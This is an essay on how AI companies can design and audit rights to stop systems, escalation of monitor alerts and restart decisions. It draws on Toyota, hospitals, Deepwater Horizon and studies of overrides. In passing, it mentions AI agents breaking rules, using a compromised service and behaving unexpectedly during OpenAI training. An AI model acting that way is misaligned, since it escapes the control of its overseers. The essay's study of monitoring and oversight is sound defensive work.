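These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. The National Law Review reports that a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Even then, Articles 14 and 26 would not help someone in the position of OpenAI's on-call staff. They cover high-risk systems in use, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market.

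### Toyota's line-stop cord

A legal right to stop something is worth little if nobody uses it. Toyota's assembly workers use theirs constantly. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, or presses a button in newer plants. A light comes on, a tune plays and a team leader walks over. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of the workstation, usually in less than a minute, and then stops unless the leader has dealt with the problem and cancelled the alarm.

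This is the same arrangement as OpenAI's rule, but with a much shorter deadline. The line stops unless someone more senior clears the problem, and the worker doesn't have to prove that the problem justifies a stop. Most pulls don't stop the line, so a worker can ask for help without feeling responsible for halting the factory.

Toyota introduced the system in California in 1984, when it reopened a closed General Motors (GM) plant as a joint venture with GM. Most of the workers had worked at the plant under GM, and some told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 that the line did not stop then even when a man fell into the pit. John Shook, who worked on the project for Toyota, recalled that GM managers were astonished that Toyota would give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that it intended to make stopping the line an obligation.

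The same people behaved very differently under new management, so their character can't have been the main obstacle. But we can't tell how much the cord achieved by itself, because Toyota also changed the training, the teams and the promises about job security, and Shook was describing a project he had worked on. The cord was also unusually easy to use, because a worker can see a badly fitted door and a false alarm wastes only seconds.

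### Patient safety alerts at Virginia Mason

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, adapted the idea in 2002 after its executives visited factories in Japan. Any employee who sees something likely to harm a patient has to report it and stop whatever could cause further harm. Senior leaders are expected to respond immediately to the most serious alerts.

Staff made only a few reports a month at first. In November 2004, a patient, Mary McClinton, died after staff injected her with an antiseptic instead of an imaging dye. Both liquids were clear and had been in unlabelled containers. Anyone in the room could have stopped the procedure under the alert system, but using unlabelled containers was normal practice and evidently did not look like an emergency.

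The hospital disclosed the error publicly and made patient safety its overriding goal. Within a few years, staff were making hundreds of reports a month. They may have reported more because leaders responded, because McClinton's death had shown what could happen, or because the hospital encouraged reports of smaller problems. The increase shows that staff will use such a right if managers keep responding, though it doesn't prove that fewer patients came to harm.

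### The unused right on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Everyone on the rig had the authority to stop work they considered unsafe.

That evening, the crew had tested whether the well was sealed. They released the pressure in the drill pipe, which should then have stayed at zero, but it repeatedly rose again, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch. One of the crew suggested a harmless cause, which he called the bladder effect. A BP supervisor was doubtful enough to ask for another test on a different pipe. Nothing flowed from that pipe, so they decided that the well had passed, less than two hours before it exploded.

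The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that neither the regulator nor the industry had a standard procedure for running or interpreting this test. Every expert it consulted dismissed the bladder explanation. The crew noticed the sign but explained it away, so a right to stop work did not help.

Reversing the burden of proof might not have been enough either, because the crew believed they had explained the pressure. They would have needed a rule that any unexplained pressure meant a failed test, and that an engineer on shore had to accept any explanation before work continued. An AI company could similarly have someone outside the on-call team check the reason for dismissing a severe alert as a false alarm.

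Fear may have played a part, though the evidence is mixed. The New York Times reported on a crew survey taken weeks earlier. Some workers feared reprisals for reporting mistakes, but almost all felt they could raise safety concerns that managers on the rig could fix. Delay was also expensive, because the rig cost BP about $1 million a day and the well was already weeks behind schedule.

BP eventually put the cost of the disaster at about $65 billion. If a one-day stop would have prevented it, stopping was worthwhile as long as the chance of disaster was above about one in 65,000. Nobody on the rig could have known the final bill, and people who can easily calculate what a delay will cost tend to have only a vague idea of how much they could lose in a disaster.

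Toyota's workers have much the same right to stop work as the Deepwater Horizon crew had, but they use it under different conditions. At Toyota the fault is visible, stopping costs little, and a leader arrives within a minute. The Deepwater Horizon crew had an ambiguous reading, stopping would have cost a lot, and it was no one's job to challenge their explanation.

### When people override AI advice

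Overriding a single output is less disruptive than stopping the whole system, and overseers do it far more often. They can err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether people follow wrong advice by asking 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The radiologists could override the suggestions, but most of them did not do so when the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right answer about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

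Training doesn't seem to solve this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. Doctors who received error-free advice from a chatbot scored 85% on a set of diagnostic cases, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73%.

Overseers can also override a system that is right, and this mistake is less obvious because nobody sees a machine fail. Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. Some doctors probably rejected correct answers. Others may have asked questions that did not produce them, whereas the researchers wrote careful instructions for the model when they tested it alone. Written cases also leave out much of what a doctor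 learns from seeing a patient.

Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied 180 radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI system was more accurate than most of them, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about releasing defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, which is a good reason to let some judges use their discretion.

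Simple arithmetic explains why overriding a good system so often makes things worse. Let *a* be the share of outputs that are correct, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects and *w* the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. Overriding improves accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*.

The table assumes that the overseer corrects half of the system's errors.

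| Correct outputs from the system | Correct outputs the overseer can spoil before doing more harm than good |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

If a system is right 99% of the time, an overseer who catches half of its errors but wrongly changes one in 100 correct outputs will lower its accuracy.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they seldom are. If software reports no bleeding on a brain scan and a radiologist disagrees, a second look takes a few minutes. If the software reports bleeding and the radiologist wrongly dismisses it, the patient could die. A hospital could therefore let one person override the software when that is the more cautious choice, but require a second reader when it isn't. It should also record how each override turned out, because it can't otherwise tell which staff resemble the 10% of judges.

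None of this is an argument against stopping a dangerous system. The experiments measured accuracy on many ordinary cases, whereas a stop is meant for a rare case in which a single error may be disastrous.

### Who may stop and who may restart

More people should have the power to stop a system when a needless stop would do less harm. Any engineer, monitor or embedded evaluator could reasonably have the power to pause a training run for an hour. Ending the run permanently or deleting its data should require more authority, because those decisions are hard to undo and investigators may need the data as evidence. For a system that customers rely on, the power to stop it could be limited to trained on-call staff, provided one of them is always available.

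People also need to know who is in charge before an emergency begins. After the first explosion on Deepwater Horizon, an engineer told the captain that he was disconnecting the rig from the well. The captain told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. The engineer pressed the button anyway, but the equipment failed. Command of the rig depended on whether it was attached to the well, and the US Coast Guard thought confusion about who was in command might have affected the decision to disconnect.

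Restarting a system should be a separate decision, made by someone other than the person who ordered the stop. In its August report, OpenAI promised to make clear who approves a restart but did not name anyone. A senior reviewer with no responsibility for the schedule would be a sensible choice, and should hear from the person who ordered the stop before deciding.

The weakest arrangement is to let the person who wants the work done decide whether to resume. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model designed for long tasks after the model behaved unexpectedly. When OpenAI restored limited access, it added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI says the user can continue if the alert was false. This is convenient for minor problems, but a user with a deadline has a reason to decide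 that the alert was false.

| Arrangement | Who can stop | Who can restart | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's severe alerts, August 2026 | Staff on call | Not named | Automatic stop planned for tests |
| OpenAI's long-task sessions | Monitor | User | Session presumably stays paused |
| Toyota's assembly line | Any worker on the line | Team leader | Line stops |
| EU AI Act | Overseer can interrupt, deployer must suspend | Not specified | Not specified |

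A stopped system should also have to meet a condition before it restarts. After the September incident, OpenAI decided to begin a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. Control Room could help enforce such decisions, because every research job that uses agents needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough. A company that stops a job should also suspend its safety case, or a researcher might be able to start the same work again under a new number.

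### If nobody answers

On a Toyota line, silence leads to a stop. OpenAI's planned timer for unanswered pages would have the same effect on its tests.

If acknowledging the alert is enough to cancel the timer, a responder who opens the message and then hesitates leaves the system running. It is unclear whether this happened in September, but somebody had acknowledged that alert. It would be safer to cancel the timer only when a named person records a decision to keep the system running and the reason for it.

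An automatic stop is a poor default where people depend on the system. A hospital that uses AI to put urgent scans at the front of the queue should fall back on its previous method, with staff ready to take over. If the hospital no longer has that method, its overseers can't safely use their right to stop the software. The hospital should check that the method is still available before a stop is needed.

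### What a needless stop costs

A pause usually only delays a training run, because developers regularly save their progress and can resume from the last saved point. The computers may sit idle, but the company can often use them for other work. Monitoring takes computing power even when nobody stops anything. Forlini reports that OpenAI expected its new controls to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training.

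Failing to stop early can delay work far longer than a brief pause would. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer and paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days in September. Stopping the September run two hours sooner might not have avoided the 11-day pause, which OpenAI used to fix weaknesses in its network. Still, that pause lasted as long as 88 three-hour pauses of the same work.

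Who loses computing time when a run is paused also affects whether people stop it. If the loss falls on the research team whose run it is, its members will dread severe alerts and may press the on-call engineer to call them false. A company could avoid this by replacing the team's lost hours from a central reserve, with enough set aside to cover the needless pauses it expects in a year. An engineer who orders a needless pause would then be using time that managers have already agreed to lose.

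## Checking that warnings get through

People may rarely follow a written rule, as with the airlines' go-around rule, so an auditor should check whether an AI company's escalation rules work in practice. Five measures can help.

| Measure | Count these | Out of these |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers escalated | Triggers that reached the required reviewer | Every event that met a trigger, including those nobody passed on |
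| Timely senior review | Reviews that began within the deadline | Every trigger that required a senior review, including those that never got one |
| Concerns answered in writing | Concerns whose author received a decision and reasons by the deadline | Every concern whose deadline has passed, including informal ones |
| Dismissed alerts found serious | Alerts that a second reviewer judges serious | All the alerts in a random sample of dismissals |
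| Retaliation complaints | People who complained of retaliation within 12 months of raising a concern | Everyone who raised a concern in a given year |

### Getting the denominator right

A list of escalations leaves out the cases nobody reported, so the auditor can't use it to work out what share of triggers were escalated. *Responding to medical emergencies* studied patients at 10 hospitals who met the calling criteria, whether or not staff had called. An auditor at an AI company could likewise pick a week at random, search the stored records for everything that met a trigger, and check what happened in each case.

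Leaving out exempted triggers can make the result look much better. In the Adelaide charts that Flabouris and colleagues reviewed, staff called the emergency team for 35% of the most serious triggers, or 60% if the auditor leaves out triggers exempted by altered criteria. Both figures are correct, but the auditor should ask for both because only the lower one shows how many triggers led to no call.

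Average review times are misleading because they leave out alerts that nobody reviewed. If reviewers look at eight of ten alerts after 20 minutes each and never look at the other two, the average is still 20 minutes. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* separates calls that staff never made from those they made late, and an AI company should likewise count missed reviews separately from late ones.

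A low number of retaliation complaints may mean that people are treated well or that they are afraid to complain. The auditor can also compare the promotions, pay rises and departures of people who raised concerns with those of colleagues in similar jobs.

Even hospitals often lack such figures. Haegdorens, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *The third Medical Emergency Teams*, asked 109 hospitals about ten recommended measures of their rapid response systems. At most 24 recorded all ten, and fewer than half recorded how quickly staff responded to a deteriorating patient. The researchers recruited hospitals largely through specialist societies, so others may well record less.

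### Why a count of reports misleads

The number of reports depends on how many problems there are and what share of them staff report. A company with 25 problems whose staff report 80% of them gets 20 reports, the same number as a company with 100 problems whose staff report 20%.

Managers often treat a low number of reports as good news. In an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), which sells hotline systems, researchers who had talked to compliance officers at many firms said that many of the firms' leaders wanted zero reports. A firm can easily achieve this by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

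A confidential survey can help separate the two explanations. The auditor asks staff whether they saw anything in the past year that somebody should have escalated, and whether they reported it. If 60 people saw something and 15 reported it, about a quarter of the problems staff noticed are getting through. People's memories are imperfect and several may have seen the same problem, but the auditor would still learn more than from the number of reports alone.

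### Hotline reports and later lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. More reports were associated with fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the work, gives the size of the effect. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their systems, roughly the gap between an average company and one more active than five in six others. The more active company had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years, and its settlements cost 20.4% less in total.

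This doesn't prove that reports prevent lawsuits. The active companies were also older, more profitable and, in a subsample, better governed, and a well-run company may encourage reports and also give people fewer reasons to sue. Companies that showed more signs of manipulating their earnings used their systems less. Reports may have deterred the manipulation, or managers who manipulate earnings may not publicize a hotline.

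One likely bias would instead hide any benefit of reporting, because a company with worse problems should have both more reports and more lawsuits. The findings are therefore decent evidence against treating a high number of reports as a bad sign, but weak evidence that increasing the number would reduce harm. They also come from hotlines that mostly handle matters such as harassment, theft and accounting, not disputes about whether an AI model is safe.

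A hotline can do harm if managers take its existence as proof that staff are behaving well. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study, warns of this false impression and notes that evidence from real companies is rare.

### Call rates and cardiac arrests

Hospitals measure how heavily staff use a rapid response team in calls per 1,000 admissions. The review *Rapid Response Teams in low and middle-income countries* gives a recommended range of 20 to 40. In the studies that Maharaj and colleagues gathered, hospitals' actual rates ranged from fewer than 5 to more than 40.

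*Long term effect of a medical emergency team on cardiac arrests* (Jones, Bellomo and colleagues, 2005) covers the four years after the Austin Hospital in Melbourne introduced such a team. Cardiac arrests fell from 4.06 to 1.90 per 1,000 admissions. Years with more calls to the team had fewer arrests, and 17 extra calls were associated with one fewer arrest.

However, about three-quarters of the fall came during the year the hospital trained its staff, before the team took any calls. The link between calls and arrests is also based on at most six annual figures. Calls generally rose while arrests fell, so anything else that improved steadily over those years could have produced the same pattern.

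Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2009), in *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, looked again at the 23 hospitals in the MERIT trial. They calculated what share of each hospital's emergency calls were early, meaning they did not involve a cardiac arrest or death. For each ten-point increase in that share, there were two fewer unexpected arrests and about one fewer unexpected death per 10,000 admissions. The share was not linked to unplanned moves to intensive care or to the combined outcome the trial was designed to measure.

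Part of this result may follow from how the early share is defined. Suppose a hospital has 50 early calls and 50 calls for arrests, an early share of 50%. If a better drug then prevents 25 of the arrests, the early share rises to 67%, although staff call no earlier than before. Arrests would fall as the early share rose, even if early calls prevented none of them.

A draft review by Allan, Yeung and colleagues (2024), *Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients*, found significantly fewer arrests in 39 of 56 non-randomised studies but in none of three randomised trials. In one of those trials, the share of patients who needed resuscitation fell from 4.86% to 3.61% after hospital wards got a response service, but the apparent benefit disappeared once the researchers adjusted for changes over time and differences between wards. Allan and colleagues still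 report that more heavily used systems did better, but they rate the evidence on arrests as low or very low quality.

A call rate is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as a target. If an AI company's monitors flag 57 severe alerts a week and senior staff hear about one a month, something is probably wrong. Even if senior staff hear about all 57, the auditor has to find out how they responded.

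### Rechecking a random sample of dismissals

To learn whether first-line reviewers are dismissing real dangers, someone has to re-examine alerts they dismissed. Suppose reviewers dismissed 5,000 alerts last year. An auditor draws 300 of them at random, a second reviewer examines each one, and none is serious.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't mean that all 5,000 dismissals were right. If 1% of them were serious, a random sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. By the usual 95% standard, the auditor can therefore say only that no more than about 1% were serious, which is 50 of the 5,000. When a sample of *n* contains no serious cases, the upper limit is roughly

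3 / *n*.

If the auditor checked a sample of 100 and found no serious cases, the full set could still contain up to about 150. If the auditor found one serious case among the 300, the best estimate would be 17 in the full set, but there could be nearly 80.

These limits hold only if the second reviewer recognises every serious alert. The auditor can test this by mixing in 20 old alerts known to have been serious, without saying which they are. If the second reviewer spots only 16, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%, or 62 alerts. The second reviewer should see what the first reviewer could have seen at the time, but not the first reviewer's decision. The second reviewer also should not work for the team whose runs set off the alerts.

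The sample has to come from all closed alerts, including those that software closed automatically or that an exemption suppressed. At 15 minutes each, 300 reviews take 75 hours. An auditor should also recheck every dismissed alert that met a compulsory trigger, because those are the most likely to matter. The auditor should report these results separately so that they don't distort the estimate for the rest.

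Sampling dismissals can't reveal dangers that the monitors never flagged. In the earlier example of 10,000 agent runs, the loose trigger missed one dangerous run, leaving it among about 9,500 unflagged ones. A random sample of 300 of those would have about a 3% chance of including it. Planting a danger is a much more efficient test.

### Drills with a planted warning

When deciding whether to bring charges, American prosecutors consider whether a company's compliance programme works, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). JD Supra quotes a question about anonymous hotlines from a 2020 version of the guidance: "Has it been used?" NAVEX lists another question, whether the company periodically tests its hotline, for example by tracking a report.

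An AI company could run a similar test of its alerts:

1. A board member approves the drill. One person on the security team also knows about it and can call it off.
2. The organisers replay a recording of an agent breaking a rule, such as the messages that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June, so that the alert arrives in the ordinary queue.
3. They record when someone opens the alert, judges it serious, passes it on and reaches a senior reviewer.
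4. They ask the senior reviewer to explain what the alert means and what should happen next.
5. They reveal the drill before anyone interrupts a service that customers need.

The fourth step matters because OpenAI's leaders heard about a compromised service in July without understanding what the agents had used it for. The organisers should run some drills at night and at weekends, when the people who normally answer may be away.

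A company can test its channel for human concerns in the same way. A volunteer reports an invented but plausible problem, such as a missing filter, and notes whether a written answer arrives and whether it addresses the problem. But the volunteer knows the report is a drill and has no reason to fear for their job, so the test can show that the channel works but not that frightened employees would use it.

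In 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA tested a large infrastructure organisation, at its request, by breaking into its network. The organisation never detected the intruders, even when they deliberately tried to provoke a response. Hofling's 1966 telephone call to nurses was also a kind of drill, in which they were given a dangerous order to see who would question it.

Even if ten out of ten drills succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% by the same 95% standard. Frequent small drills are therefore better than one elaborate exercise a year.

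Drills may also keep reviewers alert. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport X-ray software inserts pictures of fake weapons into images of real bags partly for this reason. Staff may assume that any strange alert is another drill, so they should have to treat each one as real until the organisers say otherwise.

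### How people game the measures

When managers judge people by a number, some will improve the number without improving what it is meant to measure. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe a target for English ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Recorded times bunched just under eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" some of them. Services classed anywhere from under 10% to over half of their emergency calls as life-threatening. Some of this variation was innocent, because services had no common definition, but a service could also make the target easier to meet by choosing which calls counted.

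OpenAI's 30-minute rule creates a similar temptation, since only the most severe alerts lead to a pause. Suppose a company's monitors produce 200 alerts a month, and staff rate 20 as severe and 30 as one level lower. After the company introduces a compulsory pause for severe alerts, the total stays at 200, but staff rate 8 as severe and 42 as one level lower. The lower level has gained exactly the 12 alerts that the top level lost, which safer agents would not obviously explain.

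Staff may just be using the word "severe" more carefully. To find out, the auditor can mix the 42 alerts with alerts from before the change and have someone who doesn't know the original ratings rate them all. If that person rates about 12 of the 42 as severe, but hardly any of the older alerts that staff had rated lower, staff have probably been lowering ratings to avoid pauses.

Other kinds of gaming also leave traces.

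| How someone can improve the figure | What the auditor may see |
|---|---|
| Exempt a noisy test from a trigger | Fewer triggers, but as many suppressed alerts as before |
| Open an alert to stop the clock, then leave it | Fast first responses followed by long gaps before a decision |
| Send the same reply to every concern | Nearly identical answers, and people raising the same concern again |
| Steer people towards informal conversations | Fewer reports, but no fall in the problems staff mention in surveys |
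| Escalate trivial alerts to raise the escalation rate | More escalations, but a smaller share that reviewers find serious |

The auditor can find these patterns only if the company keeps the original rating of every alert and records who changed it, when and why. Even with a full history, honest mistakes can look like gaming. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI found cases that its monitors had rated too low. Those monitors are software, so the low ratings were not attempts to protect a deadline.

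Managers can reduce the temptation by not tying bonuses to the number of severe alerts or pauses, and by having the auditor report directly to the board. Anthropic's board already gets quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, which could include the five measures. Directors should see the raw counts beside the percentages, because answering all concerns means little if only two were raised.
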